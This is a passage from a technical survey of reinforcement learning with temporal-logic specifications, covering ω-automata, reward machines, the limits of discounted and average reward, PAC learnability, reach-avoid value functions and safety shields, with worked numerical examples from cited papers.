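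A Büchi automaton has some transitions marked as accepting, and it accepts a run that takes accepting transitions infinitely often. An automaton for G F charger needs only one state, with a loop for every label, and the loops where "charger" is true are accepting.

A Rabin automaton has one or more pairs of transition sets, each with a "bad" set and a "good" set. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run takes bad transitions only finitely often and good ones infinitely often. One state is also enough for F G clean, with loops that are bad when "clean" is false and good when it is true.

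No deterministic Büchi automaton recognises F G clean. Suppose one did. If the room stays clean for long enough, the automaton must take an accepting transition. If the room then gets dirty for one step, it could still stay clean for ever afterwards, so after enough clean steps the automaton must take another accepting transition. Repeating this produces a run that the automaton accepts even though the room gets dirty infinitely often.

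A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton avoids the problem by allowing a choice early in the run. For F G clean, the automaton's first state loops on every label and has no accepting transitions. At any step, the automaton may jump to a second state, which has an accepting loop on "clean" and a transition to a trap when the room is dirty. In the product MDP, the jump becomes an extra action. An agent that jumps too early ends up in the trap, so it learns to wait until it can keep the room clean.

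Automata that allow choices at any time are less suitable, because the right choice may depend on events that haven't happened yet. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) uses a construction that restricts the automaton's choices but still allows some policy in the product MDP to reach the highest satisfaction probability possible in the original environment. Rabin automata and limit-deterministic Büchi automata recognise the same sets of runs, called ω-regular sets, and every LTL formula describes such a set.

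### From "infinitely often" to reaching one state

In 2014, Sadigh and colleagues proposed deriving rewards from a Rabin automaton, with a separate reward function for each pair. Hahn and colleagues give a counterexample with four cells in a square. The agent starts in one corner and can rest or go. Going moves it to the adjacent cell in the same row with probability p, and otherwise to the adjacent cell in the same column. The opposite corner is forbidden, and staying for ever in either cell adjacent to the starting corner satisfies the formula, so the agent only has to go once and then rest.

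However, the two neighbours belong to different Rabin pairs, and each reward function covers only one pair. An agent that lands in the unrewarded neighbour therefore leaves it and risks entering the forbidden corner. When p is one half, the best policy under either reward function satisfies the formula with probability 2/3, although resting would satisfy it with certainty.

Büchi automata have no pairs to choose between, but rewarding every accepting transition can still favour a policy that takes such transitions often over one that is more likely to satisfy the formula. Suppose one policy is certain to take an accepting transition every ten steps. Another has a 0.5 probability of taking one at every step and a 0.5 probability of never taking one. The first satisfies the formula with certainty but earns 0.1 per step on average, while the second satisfies it with probability 0.5 but earns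 0.5 per step on average.

The method of Hahn and colleagues makes frequency irrelevant:

1. Translate the formula into a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton and form the product MDP.
2. Add a sink state t, which the agent can never leave.
3. Choose a number ζ between 0 and 1. After every accepting transition, send the agent to t with probability 1 − ζ and let it continue as usual with probability ζ.
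4. Train the agent to maximise its probability of reaching t.

The training program can do this without knowing any transition probabilities, since it only draws a random number after each accepting transition. An agent that takes k accepting transitions avoids t with probability ζᵏ. This probability approaches 0 as k grows, so a run with infinitely many accepting transitions reaches t with probability 1.

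Errors come from runs that take a few accepting transitions and then no more. Suppose a corridor has 20 accepting transitions and ends in a room with none. A policy that takes the corridor never satisfies the formula, but it reaches t with probability 1 − ζ²⁰. This probability is 0.88 for ζ = 0.9, 0.18 for ζ = 0.99 and 0.02 for ζ = 0.999. If the best available policy satisfies the formula with probability 0.8 and takes no accepting transitions when it fails, an agent trained with ζ = 0.9 will choose the corridor.

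Hahn and colleagues prove that the method finds an optimal policy whenever ζ is close enough to 1. The condition (1 − ζ)f < d is sufficient, where f is the largest expected number of accepting transitions before the agent settles into its final behaviour, and d is the difference in satisfaction probability between the best policies and the next best. In the corridor example, f is 20 and d is 0.8, so any ζ above 0.96 works. In general, both numbers depend on transition probabilities that the learner doesn't know. If some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, any ζ works in theory, because only such policies reach t with probability 1.

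A ζ very close to 1 has a drawback, since at ζ = 0.999 the agent takes 1,000 accepting transitions on average to reach t. A low ζ can fail in practice even where theory allows it. Hahn and colleagues built a model with two chains of states, one like the corridor and one that leads to endless acceptance, and ran Q-learning for 20,000 episodes of 80 steps. With ζ near 0, the learner assigned the two chains equal value because it almost always reached t before the end of the wrong chain. It chose the correct chain only when ζ was near 1.

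### Why discounted reward can prefer the wrong policy

The sink-state method leaves the agent with a plain reachability task, but discounted reward can rank policies wrongly even on this task. Suppose policy A reaches the goal on the first step with probability 0.9 and otherwise never reaches it. Policy B has a 0.01 chance of reaching the goal at every step, so it takes 100 steps on average. B is better for the formula F goal because it is certain to reach the goal eventually.

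With a reward of 1 on reaching the goal, A has an expected return of 0.9. B's is the sum of 0.01 × (0.99γ)ᵏ over k ≥ 0, which is 0.01 / (1 − 0.99γ). This is about 0.09 for γ = 0.9 and about 0.50 for γ = 0.99. B overtakes A only when γ exceeds about 0.9989. If B's chance per step were 0.001, γ would have to exceed about 0.99989. A designer who doesn't know B's chance per step can't tell how high the discount factor must be.

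A cleverer reward can't fix this. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that no discounted reward machine preserves the optimal policies for reachability whatever the transition probabilities are. Their environment offers two actions at the start. The first leads directly to the goal, and the second leads to a waiting room. The proof lets the designer choose any machine and any γ, and then picks probabilities that defeat the choice:

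1. Suppose first that the direct route always works and that nobody ever leaves the waiting room. Only the direct route satisfies the formula, so it must earn more than waiting for ever, by some amount e.
2. Rewards far in the future hardly count. If they lie between 0 and 1, everything after step t adds at most γᵗ / (1 − γ), so some t makes this smaller than e/2. With γ = 0.99 and e = 0.1, t = 757 is enough.
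3. Now change the probabilities slightly. The waiting room gets a tiny chance per step of leading to the goal, so small that the agent will almost certainly still be waiting at step t. The direct route gets a tiny chance of failing for ever.
4. Waiting now reaches the goal with certainty and the direct route doesn't. But the expected returns have hardly moved, so the direct route still earns more.

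The proof does not rely on the machine having finitely many states, so it also covers rewards that depend in any way on the whole history. A similar proof works for safety conditions.

Some methods lessen the problem, although the theorem still applies to them. One that Alur and colleagues describe, by Bozkurt, Wang, Zavlanos and Pajic (2020), uses a lower discount factor in accepting states and one closer to 1 everywhere else, so that a delay in reaching an accepting state reduces the total reward only slightly. It finds optimal policies when the discount factors are close enough to 1, but how close again depends on the transition probabilities. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, likewise criticizes methods of this kind in general because it is unclear in practice how to set the parameters that ensure optimality.

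### Average reward and its own limit

The average reward of a policy is its expected reward per step over the first t steps, as t grows without limit. A finite delay does not affect this average. For reachability, Alur and colleagues use a two-state machine that gives 0 at every step before the goal and 1 at every step from then on. Policies A and B then have average rewards of 0.9 and 1, equal to their probabilities of success. For a safety condition, the machine gives 1 at every step until the first violation and 0 from then on.

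Both machines read only labels, so they work in any environment. Alur and colleagues prove that no such machine exists for G F charger. Any candidate must give a higher average reward to a run that is always at the charger than to one that never is. But if visits are rare enough, say one in every million steps, the average is almost the same as with no visits. In the proof, the agent then chooses between making rare visits forever, which is certain to satisfy the formula, and a gamble that leads to constant visits with probability just below 1. The machine gives the gamble the higher average, although the gamble is less likely to satisfy the formula.

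Average reward also doesn't depend on how long the agent takes to succeed. If policy B's chance of success were one in a billion per step, its average reward would still be 1, and the agent would prefer it to A. This preference matches the formula F goal, which sets no deadline, but few designers would want it.

### Why no fixed number of samples is enough

A designer would like a guarantee that, after N sampled steps, the learner will return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose value is within ε of the best possible. This is a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee. N may depend on ε, δ, the task and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, because the learner doesn't know them. Algorithms with such guarantees exist for discounted reward.

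Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantees for linear temporal logic (LTL) exist only if there is a fixed number H such that the first H steps of a run always decide whether it satisfies the formula. "Reach the office within 100 steps" meets this condition. "Reach the office eventually" and "never break a decoration" don't, because a run that hasn't yet reached the office or broken a decoration might still do so later.

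The argument uses two environments that look the same until the agent leaves its starting state g, which happens rarely. In both, the agent has two actions, each of which keeps it in g with probability 1 − p. In the first environment, action 1 otherwise leads to the goal h, and action 2 to a dead end q. In the second, the two actions are swapped. An agent that always takes the right action reaches h with probability 1, but one that always takes the wrong action never reaches it.

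Until the agent has left g at least once, it has no information about which environment it is in, so it can do no better than guess. The probability of seeing no exit in N samples is at least (1 − p)ᴺ. With p = 0.001, an agent that takes 1,000 samples has a 37% chance of seeing nothing useful. For a failure probability of at most δ, the number of samples must satisfy

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

With δ = 0.1, this means at least 161 samples if p is 0.01, 1,609 if p is 0.001 and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million, so no N the designer chooses is large enough for every p.

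The same two environments also rule out a guarantee for G ¬q, "never enter the dead end". Yang and colleagues extend the result to every formula without a fixed horizon. They show that each such formula has a pattern of labels for which, however many times it repeats, some continuation gives the opposite outcome to repeating it forever. They then build environments that start with a loop producing this pattern. One exit from the loop leads to more of the pattern and the other leads to the reversing continuation, which makes learning the formula as hard as learning F h.

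They also ran several published algorithms, including those of Sadigh and colleagues and Hahn and colleagues, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell. These experiments show that the difficulty affects algorithms in actual use, although the environments were designed to be hard. Many environments in practice have no important transitions this rare.

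The argument does not apply to discounted reward, because discounting means the wrong choice reduces the expected return very little. With p = 0.000001 and γ = 0.9, even the right action has an expected return of only about 0.00001, so an agent that picks the wrong one is still within any reasonable ε of the optimum. The guarantee still holds, but a policy that never reaches the goal can satisfy it.

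In *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) turn this into a general condition. An objective has a PAC algorithm if, for every ε, there is a horizon H such that any two runs with the same first H steps have values within ε of each other. Discounted reward machines meet this condition. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, a horizon of 66 steps is enough. With γ = 0.9989, the discount factor at which policy B has the same value as policy A, the horizon is over 10,000 steps. Reachability has no such horizon, because two runs can agree for any number of steps before one reaches the goal and the other doesn't.

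Average reward doesn't restore the guarantee. Safety conditions translate exactly into average reward, so a PAC algorithm for average reward would also work for safety. Alur and colleagues prove independently that no PAC algorithm for safety exists.

### A reward machine that reads states and actions

The theorem about G F charger left open whether a machine built for a particular set of states and actions could do better. Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) prove in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* that such a machine can do better for every ω-regular objective.

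The first example is a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. In LTL this is ¬petrol U (petrol ∧ X G ¬petrol). On the road, the car can stay there or drive to the station, and from the station it returns to the road. An ordinary reward function can't express this task through average reward. A car that visits once and then stays on the road for ever has an average equal to the reward for staying on the road, and so does a car that never visits the station.

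A reward machine solves this with three states, for no visits, one visit and more than one. It gives a reward of 1 at every step in the "one visit" state and 0 in the others, so the average reward is 1 if the car makes exactly one visit and 0 otherwise.

For G F charger, counting visits doesn't help, and the designer needs more information about the environment to build the machine. Suppose the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. A program can then search the product MDP for sets of states in which taking one fixed action in each state keeps the agent inside the set forever and satisfies the formula. The machine gives a reward of 1 at every step in such a set, but if the agent takes a different action there, the reward is 0 from then on. Without this rule, a robot could stop one square from the charger, still inside the set, and collect the reward without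 ever charging.

Suppose the charger lies on a loop of 100 squares. A label-only machine that rewards each visit gives an agent circling the loop an average reward of 0.01 per step. The machine of Le and colleagues gives 1 at every step, including the 99 at which "charger" is false, so the average reward no longer depends on how frequent the visits are.

This is also why their result is compatible with the earlier theorem. Alur and colleagues rule out a single machine that reads only labels and works in every environment. Le and colleagues build a different machine for each set of states and actions, and it can detect that an agent far from the charger is on its way there.

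If the designer doesn't know which transitions are possible, the machine keeps a record of those that have occurred. It applies the same rules to this partial record, and a newly discovered transition cancels an earlier penalty. There are only finitely many transitions, so the record eventually stops changing.

The drawback is that the machine can be very large. The petrol example has two places, two actions and three automaton states, which give 24 conceivable transitions and therefore 2²⁴ (nearly 17 million) possible records. Most of these would never occur, but their number still grows exponentially with the size of the environment. A person also cannot read and check the table for such a machine, as they could with the reward machines for simple tasks. When the possible transitions are known, the machine is only about as large as the automaton for the formula.

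Training for average reward raises another difficulty if nobody can reset the robot. The usual learning algorithms need every state to be reachable from every other. The product MDP can fail this condition even when the environment meets it, because the automaton may enter a state that it can't leave. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, construct reward machines that keep all states of the product reachable from one another. They prove convergence over a single unbroken run, but only for objectives that no finite beginning can violate, which include G F charger but not "never fall down the stairs".

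### Discounting the logic instead

Another reply is to change what the formula means. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) studies a version of LTL in which every temporal operator has a discount factor λ below 1 and every run gets a value between 0 and 1. F goal is worth λⁿ if the goal first becomes true at position n, so reaching it sooner gives a higher value. G safe is worth 1 − λⁿ if the first violation is at position n, and 1 if there is none, so a later violation gives a higher value. When two formulas are joined by "and", the result is the smaller of their values.

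A PAC algorithm exists for this logic. If all operators have the same discount factor λ, a program can also compile the formula into a reward machine whose discounted return equals the formula's value. If the discount factors differ, the optimal policy may need infinite memory, which no finite machine can provide.

With discounting, a run can score highly on an "always" formula even if it eventually violates it. With λ = 0.9, a run that breaks its first decoration at position 44 has a value of 0.99 for G ¬decoration. A policy that is certain to produce such a run therefore scores higher than one that breaks no decorations with probability 0.98 and breaks one immediately with probability 0.02. Contradictions can also have substantial values. No run satisfies G p ∧ F ¬p in ordinary LTL, but with λ = 0.99 a run that keeps p true for 69 steps and then makes it false has a value of almost 0.5.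 Discounting is reasonable for "as soon as possible" and "for as long as possible", but it poorly represents a rule that the agent must never break.

### Guarantees that hold only in the limit

If the formula keeps its ordinary meaning and the transition probabilities are unknown, the remaining option is a guarantee about what happens as training continues forever. In 2021, Alur and colleagues asked whether any algorithm converges to optimal policies for all LTL formulas, and Le and colleagues later answered yes.

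In stage k, their algorithm solves a discounted problem with discount factor 1 − 1/k, to an accuracy of 1/k and with a failure probability of at most 1/k². The bounds on failure probability add up to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, or about 1.64, so on average fewer than two stages fail, and with probability 1 only finitely many do. Once k is large enough, every stage that succeeds returns a policy with the best possible average reward. Under their translation, such a policy also has the best possible chance of satisfying the formula.

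For policies A and B, k is large enough only when it exceeds 891, which is when 1 − 1/k passes the threshold of about 0.9989. If B's chance per step were 0.001 instead of 0.01, k would have to exceed 8,991. At every stage before k is large enough, the algorithm can keep returning A.

Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, reach a similar guarantee without converting the task into rewards. PAC algorithms for reachability exist if the learner knows a lower bound on the smallest non-zero transition probability, so their algorithm guesses such a bound. In stage k, it assumes that no possible transition has a probability below 1/2ᵏ, collects as many samples as that assumption requires and builds a partial model of the environment. It then calculates lower and upper bounds on the chance of success from each state and extracts a policy. The permitted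 error and failure probability in that stage are also 1/2ᵏ.

The guess is eventually right, and from then on each stage has a valid PAC guarantee. The permitted error also eventually falls below the difference in value between the best policies and the next best, after which any policy within that error must be optimal. The failure probabilities again have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages return a suboptimal policy.

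In the example, the smallest transition probability is 0.01 and the difference between A and B is 0.1. The guess is low enough from stage 7, when it is 1/128, and the permitted error is small enough from stage 4. If B's chance were one in a million, the guess would not be low enough until stage 20. These stage numbers are much lower than for the algorithm of Le and colleagues, but they are a poor guide to training time because each stage needs many more samples than the one before.

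Regret, another measure of progress, adds up how far each policy falls short of the best one over the whole of training. Palasamudram and colleagues report that Majumdar and colleagues (2025) developed an LTL learning algorithm with a no-regret guarantee, meaning that the average shortfall tends to zero. This still allows infinitely many bad policies, as long as they become rare. An agent that fails in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on never stops failing, but after a million episodes it has failed only 1,000 times, or 0.1% of the time.

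### What this means for an agent trained for a finite time

Every real agent stops training at some point, and a limit guarantee does not cover the policy it has then. Palasamudram and colleagues can express the number of the last bad stage in their algorithm in terms of the environment, but the agent would need to know the environment to calculate it. An agent that has returned the same policy for 500 stages may have found the optimum, or it may not yet have seen a transition that would change its policy.

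Knowing certain facts about the environment can make it possible to bound the number of samples an agent needs. Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, study tasks such as visiting the charger infinitely often, and assume a simulator that can sample any action in any state. Their algorithm needs roughly 1/p + B/ε² samples for each pair of state and action, leaving out constants and logarithms. Here p is a known lower bound on certain transition probabilities, and B is a bound on the expected time before the agent settles into the states it will keep visiting. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid the 1/p term. Engineers may be able to justify a value for p in a simulator they wrote, but for a robot in a building they would be guessing about events nobody has seen.

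Yang and colleagues mention another option, an algorithm that runs for a fixed time and returns its policy and an error bound. The designer then at least knows how much the training has established, though the bound may be 1, which gives no information.

A deadline is often simpler. "Reach the goal within 100 steps" has a fixed horizon, so a reward machine with a step counter can express it and PAC algorithms exist for it. The best policy depends on the deadline. Within 100 steps, policy A succeeds with probability 0.9 and policy B with probability 0.63, so A is better. B overtakes A only if the deadline is 230 steps or more. The designer has to choose the deadline explicitly, but it is easier to decide whether a robot may take 230 steps than whether its discount factor should be 0.998 or 0.999.

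## Reaching a goal while avoiding failure: theory and tests

Once the agent in the coffee task has its coffee, it has to get to the office without stepping on a decoration. This is a reach-avoid objective: reach a target set of states without first entering a failure set. Landing a spacecraft without hitting the terrain has the same form. In LTL the objective is

¬failure U goal

and its reward machine needs one ordinary state, one accepting state and one rejecting state.

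| Machine state | Label | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | neither goal nor failure | u₀ | 0 |
| u₀ | goal and no failure | done | 1 |
| u₀ | failure | failed | 0 |

Taken literally, the formula allows the agent to be in the failure set when it reaches the goal, because "until" restricts only the earlier steps. The machine is stricter and matches ¬failure U (goal ∧ ¬failure).

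The reach-avoid set contains every state from which the agent can reach the goal without failing first. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, give two reasons why this set differs from the overlap between the states from which the agent can reach the goal and those from which it can stay safe for ever. The overlap wrongly includes the state of a robot whose only route to the goal crosses the failure set, because the robot can reach the goal or stay safe by standing still, but can't do both. It also omits the state of a glider that can reach the runway before it comes down, because the glider can't stay in the air for ever.

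### What a penalty trades away

The usual way to train an agent for such a task is to give it a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of ρ for failing. If the run ends when the agent does either and there is no discounting, the expected return is the probability of success minus ρ times the probability of failure.

Suppose a hasty policy succeeds in 90% of runs and fails in 10%, while a careful one succeeds in 70% and neither succeeds nor fails in the other 30%. Their returns are 0.9 − 0.1ρ and 0.7, so the careful policy is better only if ρ exceeds 2. The agent accepts one more percentage point of failure whenever it gains more than ρ percentage points of success. Designers set this exchange rate when they choose ρ, often without thinking of it that way.

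The machine above has no penalty, which amounts to ρ = 0, so it favours the hasty policy. A hard constraint instead excludes every policy whose failure probability is above a limit, say 5%. The most successful remaining policy, here the careful one, is then chosen.

Penalties cause more problems if the run continues after a failure, because the agent can then cross an obstacle, incur the penalty ρ and still collect the reward at the goal.

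### Scoring a run by its worst moment

Hsu and colleagues replace the sum with minima and maxima. Their approach comes from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that computes reach-avoid sets by solving a differential equation on a grid. The grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables, which limits the classical method to about five, so Hsu and colleagues use reinforcement learning instead.

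The designer supplies two margin functions. The target margin l(s) is zero or negative inside the target and positive outside. The failure margin g(s) is positive inside the failure set and zero or negative outside. Both are typically signed distances. The score of a run is

min over t of max { l(sₜ), the largest g up to step t }

and the agent tries to make it as low as possible. A score of zero or below means success. Take a run of three steps with target margins 2, 1 and −1 and failure margins −3, −0.5 and −2.

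| Step | Target margin | Failure margin | Largest failure margin so far | Larger of target margin and largest failure margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −3 | −3 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | −2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The smallest entry in the last column is −0.5, which means that the run succeeds and that the agent came within 0.5 of the failure set on the way. If the middle failure margin is 0.2 instead, the last column becomes 2, 1 and 0.2. The score is then 0.2, so the run fails even though the agent still ends inside the target. Later success cannot cancel the violation, and this score does not require choosing a value for ρ.

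The best achievable score V(s) satisfies a Bellman equation, in which s′ is the state that action a leads to:

V(s) = max { g(s), min { l(s), minₐ V(s′) } }

This equation can have many solutions. Suppose the agent is stuck in a state with l = 1 and g = −1. The true score is 1 because the agent never reaches the target. But every V between −1 and 1 satisfies the equation, including negative values, which would count as success. A learner that starts with a wrong value may never correct it.

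Hsu and colleagues therefore add a discount factor:

V(s) = (1 − γ) max { l(s), g(s) } + γ max { g(s), min { l(s), minₐ V(s′) } }

We can interpret 1 − γ as the probability that the run ends immediately, in which case only the current margins count. The only solution for the stuck agent is now V = 1.

### What the discounted backup guarantees

Their first result is that the discounted backup is a contraction: if two tables of estimates differ by at most 1 anywhere, they differ by at most γ after one backup. Repeated backups therefore lead to the same values from any starting table. The second is that tabular Q-learning with this backup converges to those values with probability 1, given suitable learning rates and unlimited exploration. The update is

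Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ (1 − γ) max { l(s), g(s) } + γ max { g(s), min { l(s), min Q(s′, a′) } } − Q(s, a) ]

with the innermost minimum over the next actions a′. (The paper's statement of the convergence result prints a maximum there, but with this sign convention the agent wants the lowest value.)

The third result is that discounting can make a successful state look like a failure but never the reverse, because the added term is the score for stopping now, which is never better than the best achievable score. If the three-step run ends at its last step, its discounted value at the start is −0.46 for γ = 0.99 and −0.115 for γ = 0.9. For γ = 0.8 it is 0.24, which wrongly indicates failure. As γ approaches 1, the discounted reach-avoid set grows towards the true one.

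No discounted reward machine preserves the optimal policies for reachability in every environment, and here too the designer doesn't know in advance how close to 1 the discount factor γ must be. But here, if γ is too low, states from which the agent can succeed may be classed as failures, and not the reverse. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes a backup in which discounting doesn't move the boundary between success and failure.

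This assumes that each action has only one possible outcome and that the learner keeps an exact table. A neural network can err in either direction.

### Tests on simulated vehicles

Hsu and colleagues ran all their tests in simulation. In the first, a point moves upwards at constant speed and can steer only left or right to avoid obstacles and reach a target box. They compared their reach-avoid method with ordinary Q-learning trained on a sum of costs, over 50 training runs. With a penalty of 1, ordinary Q-learning did fairly well, though its routes often passed close to obstacles. With a penalty of 0.1, it learned much more slowly. The reach-avoid method reached a higher success rate than ordinary Q-learning did with either penalty.

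They then put two thin obstacles in the way. The ordinary learner succeeded only from positions near the target. Ending each training run at the first collision helped, but the learner still hit the obstacles when it started directly below them. The reach-avoid learner was right nearly everywhere. The two methods used different discount factors, 0.95 and 0.9999, which may explain part of the gap.

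Tests on harder vehicles exposed the neural networks' errors. A false success is a state where the network predicts success but the learned policy fails, and a false failure is a state where the network predicts failure but the policy succeeds.

| Simulated task | False successes | False failures |
|---|---|---|
| Car that turns sharply | 6.6% | 5.1% |
| Car that turns slowly | 7.9% | 2.5% |
| Lunar lander | 20% | 4% |
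| Attacker evading a defender | 23.3% | 6.7% |

These rates are far too high for a safety guarantee, so Hsu and colleagues check the network's output in simulation rather than trusting it. Before the vehicle carries out an action proposed by any policy, a supervisor simulates taking that action and then following the learned reach-avoid policy. If the simulated run reaches the target safely, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the vehicle follows the reach-avoid policy, which passed the same test one step earlier. For the two cars, this reduced false successes to zero, with false failure rates of 4.8% and 2.5%.

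The zero follows from the construction and depends on an accurate simulator. In the attacker's game, the simulator must also predict the opponent's actions. Hsu and colleagues took starting states from which the attacker had beaten the learned defender and searched through 3¹⁰ (59,049) action sequences for a better defence. The search succeeded in 33% of cases. The supervisor also keeps success possible without ensuring it, so a policy that circles for ever next to the target could pass every check.

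### Adding costs and further goals

Many policies may satisfy a reach-avoid objective, and a designer usually wants the one with the lowest cost, such as the least energy used. *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Ge and Fan, 2024) argues against subtracting the cost, multiplied by a weight w, from the reward. In its example, an agent starts in A or B. From A it can reach one goal at a cost of 10 or another at a cost of 20. From B it can reach a goal at a cost of 30 or give up at no cost. It should always reach a goal at the lowest possible cost. If the 10-cost goal gives a reward of 10 and the others give 20, the agent makes the right choice in A only when w is above 1 and in B only when w is below 2/3, so no single weight works for both.

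The example depends on the unequal rewards. If every goal had a reward of 20, any positive w below 2/3 would work. Other rewards can restore the right answer, as So and colleagues acknowledge, but they object that choosing them requires prior knowledge of the solution. Even with equal rewards, the designer would need to know the cost from the worst starting state.

Their own method adds a flag and a budget to the state. The flag records whether the agent has ever entered the failure set, as "failed" does in a reward machine. Each action subtracts its cost from the budget. The agent succeeds if it reaches the goal with the flag clear and the budget at or above zero. The method trains one policy for many budgets, then searches for the smallest starting budget that still leads to success.

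In simulation, this cut costs by up to 57% compared with existing methods, at similar success rates. To swing up a pendulum, the policy pumped it back and forth, which took longer but used less energy. Its cost there was 35.3, against 92.0 for the lowest-cost existing method that reliably reached the goal. With strong noise in the actions, the costs were 132.9 and 150.2, so most of the advantage disappeared. One safety flaw, which So and colleagues point out, is that two policies that both miss the goal can get the same value even if only one of them is unsafe.

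A reach-avoid objective also ignores everything after arrival. A car can satisfy it by entering the target area so fast that it must hit the wall behind. Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Objective reinforcement learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, study the stronger task F goal ∧ G ¬failure, where the agent must stay safe afterwards too. They prove that it splits into two familiar problems. The first ignores the goal and computes from which states the agent can stay safe for ever. The second is an ordinary reach-avoid problem in which the target counts only at those states. Reaching two goals in either order splits into three problems in a similar way. The agent still needs some memory, because the right action can depend on which goal it has already reached. (Their signs are the reverse of those used here, so a positive value means success.)

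They compared their algorithm with ten others on simulated robots and a simulated F-16, and it came first or second on every task. When they added noise to the movements of a running robot, the algorithm kept its lead on the task of reaching a target and staying safe, until the noise was so strong that every method did poorly. These noise results show the best of three training runs, which may overstate the performance of methods that work only sometimes. *Exact Decomposition of Adversarial Dual-Objective Value Functions* (2026) extends the approach to problems with an opponent.

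Sharpless, So and colleagues (2026), in *Bellman Value Decomposition for Task Logic in Safe Optimal Control*, treat the reach-avoid value as the counterpart of "until" and connect many such values into a graph for longer formulas. Visiting ten targets in any order takes about 1,000 values, and each further target doubles the number. A fixed order needs only a chain of values, and in simulation their policies followed chains of up to 128 targets. In hardware tests, a drone and a four-legged robot herded three other drones through a narrow gap, and two drones made repeated deliveries around a no-fly zone, returning to the four-legged robot for supplies. These demonstrations don't establish how often the policies would fail.

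### When outcomes are uncertain

When outcomes are random, the sign of a policy's average score no longer reliably shows whether the policy succeeds. A policy that scores −10 (a success) in half of its runs and 1 (a failure) in the other half averages −4.5, which looks like a comfortable success. Minima and maxima also don't combine with averages in the way the proofs require. Sharpless and colleagues note in both papers that their results are exact only without randomness.

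*Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026) proves that, when there is a deadline, the probability of reaching a target in time without first entering the failure set exactly equals the value of an ordinary problem with additive rewards. The same holds for the reward machine at the start of this section if it also counts steps and the learner doesn't discount rewards. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) handles both costs and chance, but its practical algorithm doesn't enforce the reach-avoid condition at every stage of training.

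### Blocking unsafe actions with a shield

Unlike these methods, a shield stops an agent from failing while it learns, by blocking unsafe actions before they take effect. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), a program builds the shield before training starts, from an automaton for the safety condition and an abstraction of the environment, a rough model of everything that might happen next. The program treats the two as a game in which the environment always makes the worst possible move, and finds all positions from which the agent can still stay safe. The shield permits only actions that are certain to lead to another such position.

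Their example is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. When the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second, and up to 1 litre flows out. The valve must stay in each setting for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because at 94 litres three seconds of full inflow could bring it to 100. A penalty for overflowing would come only after the agent could no longer prevent the overflow.

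A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, while a post-posed shield lets the agent choose and replaces the action if it is unsafe. Because a post-posed shield always corrects unsafe actions, the agent may never learn to avoid them, so the shield has to stay on after training. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that learning algorithms that converge in ordinary MDPs still converge with a shield, because the environment and the shield together form another MDP. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if the action could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the abstraction.

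In their simulations, a car without a shield was still crashing at the end of training, while a shielded one never crashed and learned faster. In the submarine game Seaquest, the shield prevented all violations of two rules about surfacing and left the score about the same.

If every action carries some small risk, a shield of this kind blocks them all. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) instead compute each action's highest achievable probability of avoiding a violation over the next k steps. This requires transition probabilities for the safety-relevant part of the environment. It also gives a weaker guarantee. If each of 1,000 actions carries an independent 0.1% risk of a violation, the chance of at least one violation is 63%.

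### Three ways to impose safety

| Method | What the designer supplies | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting state in a reward machine | Labels for goal and failure | No protection | With exact tables and a deadline, the highest probability of success; failing counts the same as never arriving |
| Worst-case value function | Margins for goal and failure | No protection by itself | With exact tables and no randomness, every state marked as a success is one; with neural networks, only a check in an accurate simulator ensures this |
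| Shield against any possible violation | A safety condition and a correct abstraction | No violations, if the agent starts in a safe position | No violations while the shield stays on; no guarantee of reaching the goal |

Of the three, only the shield protects a real robot from its first step, but it needs a model of the danger before training begins. The other two can learn about the danger by running into it, so they suit training in a simulator. Hsu and colleagues' supervisor falls between these approaches because it uses a learned value function as a shield after training.

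A designer can also combine a reward machine with a shield. In the office, the reward machine can specify the coffee errand while the shield blocks every move onto a decoration. The rejecting state is still worth keeping, because if somebody moves a decoration to a square that the abstraction marks as free, the shield won't stop the agent from walking into it. Only the transition to "failed" will then record the mistake.

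## Simulation experiments with specifications written in advance

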